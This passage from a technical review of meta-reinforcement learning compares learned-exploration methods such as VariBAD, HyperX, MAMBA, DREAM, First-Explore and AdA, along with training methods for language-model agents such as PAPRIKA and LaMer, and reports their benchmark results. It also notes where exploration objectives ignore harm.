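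VariBAD compared the method with three hand-coded strategies. One was given the goal's location and went straight there, so its score is an upper limit. The Bayes-optimal strategy searched the remaining cells systematically and matched this limit from the second episode. Posterior sampling picked a cell that could contain the goal, took the shortest route to it and picked again, often crossing cells it had already searched. It needed six episodes to reach the limit. VariBAD, averaged over 20 training runs, reached it in the third.

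The decoder can translate the belief into a predicted reward for each cell, so the researchers could also check what the agent had learned. The predictions ruled out cells as the agent visited them and settled on the goal once the agent found it, although they were generally a little too high for cells that could still contain the goal. Both VariBAD and RL² came close to the Bayes-optimal strategy, but only 4 of the 20 VariBAD runs and none of the RL² runs learned it exactly. RL²'s score fell after the fourth episode, where its training trials had ended, but VariBAD's did not.

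There is no proof that VariBAD reaches the Bayes-optimal policy. Results in the gridworld support the claim that it comes close, because the researchers could write down the optimal policy there and compare VariBAD with it. In larger tasks, they could compare it only with other learned agents.

### Simulated robots

The larger tests used six locomotion environments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agent had to discover things like which way to run, how fast to run, or how its own body behaved. VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode of 200 steps. VariBAD scored higher than RL² in five environments and about the same in the sixth, over 10 training runs each. In several environments, VariBAD performed almost as well in its first episode as an agent that knew the task from the start. PEARL began to perform well only in the third episode. In the task with two possible running directions,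 it sometimes ran the wrong way throughout the first two episodes.

These environments give reward at nearly every step, so a few movements are enough to identify the task. They therefore test fast inference more than long search. PEARL also still needed far less training data. The researchers estimate that it trained in about 24 hours on the running-direction task, compared with 48 for VariBAD and 60 for RL².

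Another test used three robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. The table gives success rates in percent on new goals, after 10 episodes of adaptation for the older methods and in the first episode for VariBAD.

| Method | Episode | Reach | Push | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 10 | 48 | 74 | 12 |
| PEARL | 10 | 38 | 71 | 28 |
| RL² | 10 | 45 | 87 | 24 |
| VariBAD | 1 | 100 | 100 | 29 |

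The figures for the older methods come from the benchmark's own paper, so differences in tuning may account for part of the gap. The 29% for picking and placing is an average over 20 runs. The agent learned to solve the task in six of them and learned nothing in the other 14.

### When training never finds the reward

Zintgraf and colleagues think the 14 runs failed because the agent did not explore enough during meta-training. VariBAD relies on the randomness of its policy for outer exploration. The decoder also needs this exploration, because it can learn what distinguishes tasks only from data in which the tasks differ.

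A later paper, *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2020), isolates the problem with a simulated two-legged runner. The rewarded direction is either forward or backward, but the runner gets a signal only after moving more than 5 units from its start. The best strategy is to go that far one way and turn around if that direction was wrong. VariBAD scored −1.1, RL² −0.7 and PEARL −0.1, so none of them learned this strategy. An agent given the exact belief, computed by hand, scored −3.0. Better inference would therefore not have helped, because during training the agents never tried the behaviour that the belief was supposed to guide.

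The researchers' remedy, HyperX, adds two bonuses to the reward during meta-training. The first rewards unfamiliar hyper-states, so a place the agent knows well can earn the bonus again when the agent's belief has changed. To measure familiarity, a network $f$ is trained to copy the output of a fixed random network $g$ on the hyper-states visited so far, and the bonus is the remaining error, $\|f(s^+) - g(s^+)\|^2$. Beliefs mean little early in training, so the second bonus rewards visits to states where the decoder predicts badly, which gives the decoder the data it needs to improve. Both bonuses shrink over training so that the final policy pursues only the real reward. HyperX scored 819.6 on the runner task, compared with 462 with only the novelty bonus and −0.7 with only the prediction bonus. In another test, an agent could search tall grass for treasure or accept a penalty to climb a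 hill and see where the treasure was. HyperX learned to climb in all 10 runs, while VariBAD always searched the grass. The researchers state that they do not care about reward lost during meta-training, which is reasonable in a simulator but would not be if the losses were real damage.

### When the task is unlike any in training

Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. If every training kitchen kept its pan in a cabinet and the new one has it on a hook behind the door, an exact Bayesian robot would open all four cabinets and then have no hypothesis left. A neural encoder would still output a mean and a variance here, and the variance may be low, so low variance doesn't show that the encoder's answer is correct.

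In such cases, Zintgraf and colleagues expect the encoder's inference to be wrong and the policy to act poorly on a belief unlike those it encountered in training. They suggest keeping the decoder running after training, since large prediction errors might indicate that the task is unfamiliar, but they did not test this. The same failures would affect any estimate of danger that an agent computes from its belief.

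### MAMBA: a belief inside a world model

VariBAD uses its predictions only to shape the belief, but an agent can also practise on predictions. Dreamer, a method for ordinary reinforcement learning, trains a network called a world model to predict what will happen next, and improves its policy on this simulated experience. Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024) point out in *MAMBA* that Dreamer closely resembles VariBAD, since both compress a history into a few numbers and use them to predict and act. But Dreamer trains on fragments of 64 steps, which may leave out the moment when the agent discovered its task. MAMBA feeds the whole trial into the world model and adds the reward and the time to the model's inputs.

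The table gives each method's average return over four training runs and the approximate number of environment steps, in millions, it needed to converge. In the rooms tasks, the agent has to find a goal in each room in turn. In the reacher tasks, a two-jointed arm has to touch hidden goals in the right order.

| Task | VariBAD | HyperX | MAMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 218.0 (10) | 204.0 (15) | 242.2 (2) |
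| 3 rooms | 158.7 (100) | 111.8 (100) | 156.2 (6) |
| 6 rooms | −11.0 (100) | −15.7 (100) | 94.5 (6) |
| Reacher, 1 goal | 473.7 (150) | 505.9 (150) | 655.5 (10) |
| Reacher, 4 goals | 0.0 (150) | −0.5 (150) | 77.7 (10) |

VariBAD does as well as MAMBA with three rooms but fails with six. Rimon and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the decoder, which must predict the whole trial, including rooms the agent has not reached. When they had VariBAD predict only a window of 10 steps around the present, its returns with four and five rooms improved. Predicting the whole trial worked best on the 5-by-5 grid, which had a single goal, so how much the decoder should predict depends on whether the task splits into independent parts.

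They support this with a theorem about tasks made of $K$ independent parts, each with $D$ quantities that vary between tasks. An agent estimates the distribution of each part separately from $N$ training tasks and then acts Bayes-optimally for the estimate. Under mild smoothness assumptions, with probability at least $1 - 1/N$, its expected return falls short of the true optimum by at most

$$K \cdot \mathcal{O}\left(\left(\frac{\log N}{N}\right)^{\alpha/(2\alpha + D)}\right)$$

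where $\alpha$ describes how smooth the distribution is. Estimating all the parts together replaces $D$ in the exponent with $D \times K$. With $\alpha = 1$, $D = 1$ and four rooms, and ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 8 times as many training tasks if the agent treats the rooms separately and 64 times as many if it doesn't. The theorem assumes exact planning, so it explains why splitting a task can help but guarantees nothing about MAMBA itself.

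MAMBA is slower to train than Dreamer because it has to process every trial from the beginning, though it took no longer than VariBAD on the one-goal reacher task. It was also less sensitive to its settings than VariBAD, whose best configuration scored 473.7 on that task while two other published configurations scored 104.6 and 20.4.

A newer method, *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026), also uses the learned model while the agent is acting. Before each action, it simulates several possible futures and updates the belief within each one, so the agent can account for what it would learn. An idealized version that solves every step exactly provably converges to the Bayes-optimal policy, but the practical version only approximates those steps. More simulation improved the practical version's results in a small gridworld but slightly worsened them when the agent had to find the maximum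 of an unknown function. The RL² agent used for comparison learned neither task, possibly because of poor tuning, so the experiments do not show how much the planning adds over a well-trained RL² agent.

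## DREAM: training the explorer separately

RL² and VariBAD each train one policy both to search and to use what the search finds. Early in training the policy can do neither, and Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* that this makes each skill harder to learn. If the robot opens the right cabinet in its first episode and sees the better pan, but hasn't yet learned to fetch a pan it has seen, the next dinner is no better and training gives the search no credit. And as long as the robot rarely searches, it gets little practice at using what a search reveals.

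Their method, DREAM, trains two policies on separate objectives. An exploration policy $\pi^{\text{exp}}$ acts in the first episode of a trial, and an exploitation policy $\pi^{\text{task}}$, whose job is to earn reward from what the agent knows, acts in the rest. Only the later episodes count:

$$\mathcal{J}(\pi^{\text{exp}}, \pi^{\text{task}}) = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim p(i),\; \tau^{\text{exp}} \sim \pi^{\text{exp}}}\left[V^{\text{task}}(\tau^{\text{exp}}; i)\right]$$

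Here $i$ identifies the task, $\tau^{\text{exp}}$ is the record of the exploration episode, and $V^{\text{task}}$ is the exploitation policy's expected total return in the later episodes, given that record.

### Why one policy learns slowly

Liu and colleagues work out how much this coupling slows learning in a bandit problem simple enough for a proof. A trial has two episodes of one action each. In the first, the exploration episode, one action reveals which task the agent is in, and the others reveal nothing. The revealing action is the same in every task. In the second episode, one action earns 1 point and the others earn 0, and the rewarded action differs from task to task.

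RL² values each exploratory action by the reward it currently expects afterwards. At first the revealing action leads to little reward, because the agent hasn't yet learned which action each task rewards. The revealing action's estimated value can then fall below that of the useless actions, and a learner that mostly takes its highest-rated action will seldom try it again. Even an agent that chooses among eight actions at random takes the revealing action and then the rewarded one in only 1 trial in 64, and this must happen in every task before its estimates are reliable.

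An explorer trained to identify the task can learn that an action is informative by seeing that it reveals which task the agent is in, even if the agent doesn't go on to use that information well.

The proof covers a longer version in which the agent must take $H$ actions in the right order, both to reveal the task and to earn the reward. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, $|\mathcal{M}|$ tasks and uniformly random behaviour during training, the expected numbers of samples needed to learn the best exploration policy are

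$$\text{DREAM: } \mathcal{O}\big(|\mathcal{A}|^H \log |\mathcal{A}|^H\big), \qquad \text{RL²: } \Omega\big(|\mathcal{A}|^{2H}\, |\mathcal{M}| \log |\mathcal{A}|^H\big)$$

The first expression is an upper bound and the second a lower bound, so the gap is at least a factor of about $|\mathcal{A}|^H |\mathcal{M}|$. This construction has as many tasks as action sequences, so with eight actions the factor is 64 for $H=1$ and 4,096 for $H=2$, ignoring constants. The result applies to agents that store their estimates in a table, in an environment built to show the problem, and doesn't establish how large the gap is for neural networks in ordinary tasks. In simulations where the agents acted less randomly, DREAM learned faster and RL² more slowly.

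### E-RL²: exploratory episodes without a score

Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a simpler change to RL². Their version, E-RL², divides each trial into exploratory episodes and scored ones. The network still receives every reward as an input, but the training algorithm sets the exploratory rewards to zero when it computes the return from step $t$:

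$$R_t = \sum_{j \ge t} \gamma^j\, r_j\, \chi_j$$

The indicator $\chi_j$ is 0 in exploratory episodes and 1 in the others. Returns from exploratory episodes therefore do not count toward the objective, like those from the first $K$ episodes in the general meta-training objective.

Stadie and colleagues tested the method in Krazy World, a gridworld whose colours and controls can change between tasks. Some squares give a point, some make the agent slide, and some kill it and end the episode. The agents explored for three episodes, and the researchers scored the next two. RL² usually found one goal square and then stopped exploring. E-RL² achieved the best final score, although its results varied most early in training. In a second test, it solved many 20-by-20 mazes, while RL² solved them only sporadically.

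The researchers also counted visits to the deadly squares. By their standard, even an efficient agent dies on such a square exactly once, then avoids that kind.

E-RL² removes the immediate penalty for exploring, but exploration and exploitation remain coupled because an exploratory action still earns credit only through reward in later episodes. Beck and colleagues point out that discarding the early rewards also makes the training signal sparser. RL² learns slowly in Liu and colleagues' bandit even though the objective there already ignores the exploration episode's reward.

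### An encoding of what the task requires

DREAM lets the exploitation policy learn before the agent can explore. During meta-training, every task has an ID $i$, such as a training kitchen's serial number, which doesn't describe the task. An encoder network, $F_\psi(z|i)$, turns the ID into a short list of numbers $z$, and the exploitation policy receives $z$ along with the current state. Through repeated practice in kitchen 17, the encoder and the policy can learn where the pans are, even if the explorer has never found them.

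The encoding could also contain useless details, such as the colour of the walls. An explorer trained to recover all of $z$ would then waste time looking at them. DREAM therefore charges for the information in the encoding:

$$\max_{\psi,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{i,\; z \sim F_\psi(z|i)}\left[V^{\pi_\theta^{\text{task}}}(z; i)\right] - \kappa\, I(z; i)$$

The mutual information $I(z;i)$ measures how much knowing $z$ reduces uncertainty about the ID, and $\kappa$ sets how heavily that information is penalized. This penalty is called an information bottleneck. Training pushes the encoding to keep only the details that raise the policy's reward by more than they add to the penalty.

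In practice, the encoder maps each task $i$ to a point $f_\psi(i)$ and adds random noise. The information penalty then becomes the squared length of $f_\psi(i)$, which pulls all the encodings towards zero. Two kitchens that differ only in wall colour can share an encoding without hurting the policy's performance. If their pans are in different places, the encodings must stay far enough apart for the policy to distinguish them despite the noise.

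### Paying the explorer for information

The exploration policy's objective is to produce a record from which one can recover $z$. Formally, it maximizes the mutual information between the record and the encoding:

$$I(\tau^{\text{exp}}; z) = H(z) - H(z\,|\,\tau^{\text{exp}})$$

The first term is the uncertainty about $z$ before exploring, and the second is what remains afterwards. Computing the second exactly is difficult, so another network, the decoder $q_\omega(z|\tau^{\text{exp}})$, learns to estimate $z$ from the record. Its average log-probability for the correct encoding gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

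$$I(\tau^{\text{exp}}; z) \ge H(z) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q_\omega(z|\tau^{\text{exp}})\right]$$

Liu and colleagues split this bound into a reward for each step:

$$r_t^{\text{exp}} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim F_\psi(z|i)}\left[\log \frac{q_\omega(z|\tau^{\text{exp}}_{:t+1})}{q_\omega(z|\tau^{\text{exp}}_{:t})}\right] - c$$

The fraction compares the decoder's estimate after the step with its estimate before. When the robot opens a cabinet and finds the pan, the correct encoding becomes more probable and the reward is positive. Opening the same cabinet again adds no information, so the reward is $-c$, where $c$ is a small constant penalty that discourages unnecessary steps. When the rewards are summed over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the total improvement in the decoder's estimate minus $c$ times the number of steps.

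The implementation measures improvement by distance. If $g_\omega$ is the decoder's guess, the reward is

$$r_t^{\text{exp}} = \|f_\psi(i) - g_\omega(\tau^{\text{exp}}_{:t})\|^2 - \|f_\psi(i) - g_\omega(\tau^{\text{exp}}_{:t+1})\|^2 - c$$

For example, a step that reduces the squared distance from 0.5 to 0.2 earns a reward of 0.29 when $c = 0.01$, the value used in most of the experiments.

This objective does not penalize the explorer for losing reward or causing damage. The explorer uses the environment's reward only as evidence about the task, and the penalty $c$ is the same for every step, whether or not the step does harm. A robot that breaks a glass while opening a cabinet therefore receives the same exploration reward as one that opens it carefully, if both learn equally much about $z$ in the same number of steps. If breaking the glass reveals more about $z$, the robot that breaks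 it receives a higher reward, which is a problem for any attempt to make such exploration safe.

All four networks train together. In each trial, the explorer acts for one episode, then the exploitation policy acts for one. In every other trial, the exploitation policy receives the decoder's estimate instead of the encoder's output, so that it also trains on the kind of input it will have at test time. After meta-training, the agent enters an unfamiliar kitchen without a useful ID. It explores for one episode, the decoder converts the record of that episode into an estimate of $z$, and the exploitation policy acts on the estimate.

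Liu and colleagues prove that policies that jointly optimize DREAM's objectives get as much reward as the best policy that knows the task from the start. The proof assumes sufficiently expressive networks, an exploration episode long enough to gather the needed information, and an environment in which the agent can keep revisiting every situation. The last assumption is unnecessary if the agent gets more exploration episodes. As with VariBAD, training a neural network is not guaranteed to reach this optimum.

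### Buses, ingredients and a sign

The researchers built new tests because popular benchmarks mostly vary the reward, for example by changing how fast a simulated animal should run. An agent can explore those tasks by trying out possible solutions. In the new tests, the behaviour useful for exploring differs from the behaviour that later earns reward. Each trial had one exploration episode and one scored episode, and the results are averages over three training runs.

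In a gridworld, four coloured buses lead to four possible destinations, and the routes change between tasks. The agent finds out its destination at the start of each episode, so it has to explore without knowing which bus it will need. DREAM learned to ride three of the buses and infer where the fourth went. It also ignored grey buses that never helped. Without the information bottleneck, it spent time on the grey buses and ran out of steps. In another version, a map showed all the routes, and DREAM learned to walk to it.

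E-RL² did no better on these tasks than an agent that never explored. The same was true of IMPORT, a method by Kamienny and colleagues that also uses task IDs but trains exploration and exploitation together. VariBAD learned more slowly and reached the same poor result after about 3 million steps. An ideal version of PEARL's posterior sampling also fell short, because an agent acting on a guess about the routes has no reason to consult the map.

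The cooking test hides ingredients in three fridges, and the agent must later put two of the ingredients in a pot in the right order. DREAM learned to check every fridge and then fetch what the recipe required. E-RL² checked them only sometimes, and its return was 3.8 times lower. DREAM also did nearly as well as possible on a held-out arrangement of ingredients, but only one of the 64 arrangements was held out. In a harder variant with seven ingredients and the recipe hidden, DREAM earned about twice the reward of the next best method, E-RL².

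In the last test, the agent saw a three-dimensional room through images of 80 by 60 pixels. A sign behind a barrier named the colour of the object to collect, and the agent lost 1 point for collecting a wrong object. DREAM learned to walk around the barrier and get the colour from the sign. The methods that trained both skills together avoided all the objects and scored close to zero. The test shows that DREAM can learn from images, but it doesn't show that DREAM can read, because there were only three possible signs.

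Liu and colleagues report 90% higher returns than earlier methods. That figure applies to tasks designed to separate exploration from exploitation, with a score that ignores the exploration episode. This scoring is fairer to E-RL², which also ignores reward from the first episode, than to VariBAD, which was designed to maximize reward over the whole trial. The VariBAD they tested also differed from the published one. They kept its encoder's variance fixed at a tiny value because learning the variance made no difference, and they left the divergence term out of the training objective. DREAM came close to the best possible return with nearly all the hyperparameter values (settings chosen before training) that the researchers tried. But they had designed or adapted the benchmarks themselves, so this doesn't show how easily the method transfers to other environments.

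### Learning to read a floor plan

*Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Suri and colleagues, 2023) tested whether DREAM could discover a more complicated source of information. The agent had to find the blue office in a twelve-room building whose layout changed from task to task. A floor plan gave the office's location in phrases such as "the second office in the third row", but the agent saw the text only as an image and began with no knowledge of language. It lost 0.1 points per step in the scored episode and received no points for visiting the floor plan.

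The explorer learned to go to the floor plan, and the exploitation policy then walked almost directly to the right office. Demonstrations of shortest routes helped train the exploitation policy, but the explorer received none. In a version with pictures instead of text, RL², VariBAD and IMPORT all learned to check some of the offices and often missed the right one. Checking every office would have scored as well as using the floor plan, since time in the exploration episode was not penalized, but none of them learned to do that either.

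When the researchers changed the floor plan's text to a description that had never appeared in training, the agent still found the office. It did less well with chains of directions such as "above the office left of" another office. After training on chains of zero, one or three directions, it reached the correct office only 37% of the time with chains of two, but the correct office or a neighbouring one 80% of the time. It had apparently learned to follow parts of these descriptions.

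The explorer's strategy also depended on the number of training buildings. With only five, it stopped using the pictorial floor plan and looked into a few offices instead, because this was enough to tell the five buildings apart. This strategy failed in new buildings. The explorer's objective rewards any evidence that identifies a training task, even if that evidence wouldn't identify a new one.

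### First-Explore: when exploring costs reward

In many settings, the reward from every episode counts, including episodes spent exploring. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, show that agents trained on total reward in such settings may learn not to explore at all. One of their tests, the Dark Treasure Room, is a 9-by-9 grid with eight hidden objects, each with a fixed value between −4 and 2. Stepping on an object's square adds its value to the agent's reward, at most once per episode.

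A newly found object is worth −1 on average. One in three is positive, with an average value of 1, so an agent that returns only to good finds can expect a total of

$$-1 + n \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}$$

from the discovery if it can make $n$ return visits. Exploration pays only when $n$ is greater than 3. After the first of ten episodes, the agent therefore has to make use of good finds in more than a third of the remaining nine. An untrained agent can't do this reliably, so exploration lowers its score and training teaches it to stay still. Once it stays still, it finds nothing with which to practise. In DREAM's bandit, the informative action received too little credit, but here the reward actively discourages it.

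First-Explore also trains two policies, which share most of one transformer, but it needs no task IDs. Exploratory and exploitative episodes alternate during training. The exploit policy receives the record of all exploratory episodes so far and tries to maximize its return. When that return beats the previous best in the trial, the explore policy learns to imitate the exploratory episode that came just before. The exploit policy learns to imitate its own episodes that match or beat the previous best.

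After training, the researchers have the agent explore for $k$ episodes and exploit for the rest. They try different values of $k$ on new tasks and keep the one with the highest total reward, including reward lost while exploring. This lost reward therefore affects how long the agent explores, but not how it explores.

Norman and Clune tested the method in two settings besides the treasure room. In a ten-armed bandit, the first arm always gave a reward of 0.5, and the others had average rewards drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0. In Ray Maze, the agent used distance measurements to find its way to one of three locations, each with a 30% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise giving -1. The table shows average total reward over five training runs (or five evaluations for UCB1 and Thompson sampling, which need no training).

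| Method | Bandit, 100 pulls | Dark Treasure Room | Ray Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | – | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | – | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| UCB1 | 116.8 | – | – |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | – | – |
| Random actions | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

In four of five runs on the bandit, RL² learned to pull only the first arm and earned exactly 50 points. In Ray Maze, RL² and VariBAD learned to turn on the spot, which avoided all the traps but also all the treasure. First-Explore took losses at first but came fairly close to the theoretical maximum of 0.64. In the treasure room, the HyperX agent gradually learned to stay still as its exploration bonuses shrank to zero, and training it ten times as long led to the same result.

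Norman and Clune tested this explanation by removing the need to sacrifice reward early on. When the bandit's first arm gave a reward of 0 instead of 0.5, RL² scored 117.9 and First-Explore 128.4. When the treasure room had no negative objects, VariBAD scored 9.6, RL² 7.2 and First-Explore 11.1. First-Explore still scored highest, but the other methods no longer failed, which supports the claim that the early sacrifice had caused their failures.

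One weakness of the explore policy is that training rewards it for helping the next exploitative episode, not for preparing further exploration. For example, someone with four days to search a plain, starting from the centre each morning, should search a different quarter each day. A spiral from the centre covers as much new ground on the first day, but the searcher must cross that ground again on the second. Norman and Clune suggest giving the explore policy credit for all later exploitative episodes. They also warn that the policy could be unsafe in some environments, since penalties have little effect on what it does.

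Norman and Clune criticize DREAM mainly for its dependence on task IDs. An ID is an arbitrary label, so the encoder can't infer anything about a new training task from earlier ones. It has to learn each task through repeated practice, which would be difficult if every training environment were unique or if finding any reward already required skilled exploration. First-Explore can apply what it has learned to a new training task immediately, and could in principle progress from easy tasks to hard ones. Norman and Clune did not compare the two methods experimentally.

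## Learned exploration in larger agents: AdA and language models

Most of the agents described so far had small networks and trained on one family of tasks, such as mazes or bandits. In January 2023, DeepMind showed that RL²'s approach also works with a much larger network and billions of tasks. Since 2025, researchers have applied the approach to language models, which bring general knowledge to a new task and can write down what they learn from it.

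### AdA: billions of tasks in a simulated world

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA (Adaptive Agent), an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world that it sees in first person. Each task combines a landscape, some objects, a goal and a set of production rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with new objects when the two come close together. Some tasks hide the rules, so the agent has to experiment to find out which objects to combine. More than $10^{40}$ tasks are possible, and the single-player agent's training tasks came from a pool of 25 billion.

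An episode lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets. Training trials had one to six episodes, and AdA's memory persisted until the end of the trial, as in RL². (Bauer and colleagues use "trial" and "episode" the other way round.) The memory is a transformer that can use the previous 1,800 steps, enough for six full episodes. A GRU of the same total size adapted poorly in this world, although GRUs did better than transformers in the dark-room test. Giving the GRU a way to look up its stored past states removed most of the difference.

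Random tasks are usually too hard or too easy to teach the agent much, so an automatic curriculum selects the training tasks. It keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, which is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. The estimate uses only the last episode of each trial, so the curriculum favours tasks that the agent still does badly on after several attempts. Agents trained on randomly chosen tasks scored much lower.

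The largest networks also needed distillation early in training. For the first 4 billion steps, AdA learned partly by imitating the action probabilities of a smaller, already trained agent. A transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million without distillation, but clearly better with it.

### AdA's progress over repeated attempts

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks, in trials of up to 13 episodes. They scored the last episode of each trial relative to an agent trained further on the test tasks. On more than 80% of the tasks, AdA's score rose with the number of episodes. The second episode brought the largest gain. In single-episode trials, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on such trials, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempt worse.

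The improvement stopped after about 13 episodes. When the researchers trained the agent on trials of up to 24 episodes and lengthened its memory, it kept improving in trials longer than 30 minutes.

Human players and AdA also attempted 30 hand-designed tasks. The median score of both rose over repeated episodes, and AdA's rose at least as steeply at first. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the results are better evidence about the speed of improvement than about who played better. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not. One of these required using an object as a tool to move another, which AdA's training tasks very rarely require.

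In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA tried different combinations of objects until it reached either the solution or a dead end. After finding the solution, it collected the right objects more efficiently in later episodes. Bauer and colleagues call this exploration "hypothesis-driven". They based this description on watching the agent's behaviour, not on comparing it with a known optimal strategy.

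### Language models that settle too early

A language model can act as an agent if a program carries out the actions it writes and adds the results to its context, the text the model can read at once. The context serves the same function as the hidden state in RL². The weights stay fixed, so any adaptation is in-context reinforcement learning.

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could explore this way without special training. The prompt described a bandit and the results of earlier pulls, and the model chose the next arm. Models of that time did not explore reliably without considerable help. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes the typical failure as short-sighted greed, in which the model keeps choosing arms that have already given rewards.

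*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in the GPT-5 family. In one test, GPT-5 had 36 queries to find the highest point of a hidden function with many moderate hills and one tall, narrow peak. A simple program spent 80% of its queries on random points across the whole range and the rest near the best point found. It reached 94% of the maximum on average, and GPT-5 reached 85%. In a tree where the branches with good early rewards led nowhere, a similarly simple program reached 94% and GPT-5 reached 58%. The researchers ran GPT-5 without its reasoning mode, but reasoning may not have helped, since the smaller GPT-5 mini scored lower with reasoning than without it on all three tasks in the study.

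Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs and keeping the best result improved the models' scores. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that this cannot help an optimal searcher on these tasks, so the models' single runs must have been far from optimal.

Language models also bring associations from their earlier training, and *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that these bias how the models explore a bandit. An RL² agent does not have this problem, because it receives each arm only as a number. In preliminary tests for the same paper, models with 8 billion parameters explored too little, while one with 14 billion did about as well as one with 32 billion.

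### Newer models in unfamiliar games

The strongest models improved greatly during 2026. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. People could solve all of the games, but in March 2026 the leading AI models scored below 1%. The score also depends on the number of actions taken. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the measure of efficiency is squared, so needless actions lower the score steeply.

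GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. In that setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average.

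Memory therefore accounts for much of the difference between scores, since an agent that forgets what it has tried is likely to try it again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is less clear how far the improvement extends to other kinds of games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private benchmark on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored lower than Opus 4.8. The benchmark's designer thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, but doesn't know what data Anthropic used. Anthropic has not explained the gain, so smaller models with published methods provide better evidence about how to train exploration.

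### PAPRIKA: learning from the better attempts

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on ten groups of text tasks, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship and a murder mystery. In twenty questions, each secret word is a separate task. The model gets one episode per task, usually of up to 20 turns. It can use an early answer to choose a later question, but it never gets a second attempt at the same task, so their method, PAPRIKA, assigns no credit across attempts.

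For most tasks, the model first generates 20 episodes, with extra randomness in its choice of words as outer exploration. The researchers pair the best episode $h^w$, which succeeds in the fewest turns, with a randomly chosen worse one, $h^l$. The model learns to imitate the best episodes, and then trains on the pairs to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w|h_{:t}^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w|h_{:t}^w)} - \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l|h_{:t}^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l|h_{:t}^l)}\right)\right]$$

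Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the initial model, $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ scales the comparison. The objective rises when the actions in the better episode become more likely and those in the worse one less likely, relative to the initial model. Training favours questions that rule out half the possible answers because they tend to lead to shorter episodes, even though no part of the objective rewards curiosity directly.

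The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which raised its average success rate over the ten groups by 47% relative to the original model. They also tested transfer by leaving one group out of training. Training on only the other groups raised the model's success at identifying the best arm of a bandit after 20 pulls from 42.25% to 62.25%. The model barely improved at Mastermind, a code-guessing game, when that was the group left out. All these tests compare the trained model with the original, so they don't show whether PAPRIKA does better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

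### LaMer: credit for a useful failure

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, made that comparison with a method closer to RL². In their method, LaMer, a task is a single problem, such as one MineSweeper board, and the model gets up to three episodes to solve it. Every episode begins from the same starting state, and the trial ends when the model succeeds. An action at step $t$ of episode $n$ receives credit for

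$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

The first term is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the episode. The sum adds the returns of later episodes, each multiplied by $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ once for every episode of delay.

This factor, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, determines whether a failed but informative attempt is worthwhile. Suppose success earns 10 points, and the model can either guess in up to three episodes, with a 50% chance of success in each, or spend the first episode gathering information and then win the second for certain. With $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0.6$ and no discounting within episodes, guessing is worth 6.95 points and exploring 6. With $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0.9$, guessing is worth 8.26 and exploring 9. In the experiments, 0.9 worked better for MineSweeper, while 0.6 was best for Webshop, a simulated online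 shop, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

After a failed episode, the model has to write a reflection that identifies its mistakes and gives a new plan. This reflection and a record of the earlier attempts are included in the next episode's context. Training reinforces the reflection according to the reward in the next episode, so the model also learns which reflections are useful.

The table compares LaMer with the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method in the study, both using the same 4-billion-parameter model. It shows the percentage of tasks solved within one or three attempts. "With memory" means the ordinary agent also received its earlier attempts and reflections at test time.

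| Method | Attempts | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 1 | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary RL | 3 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| Ordinary RL with memory | 3 | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
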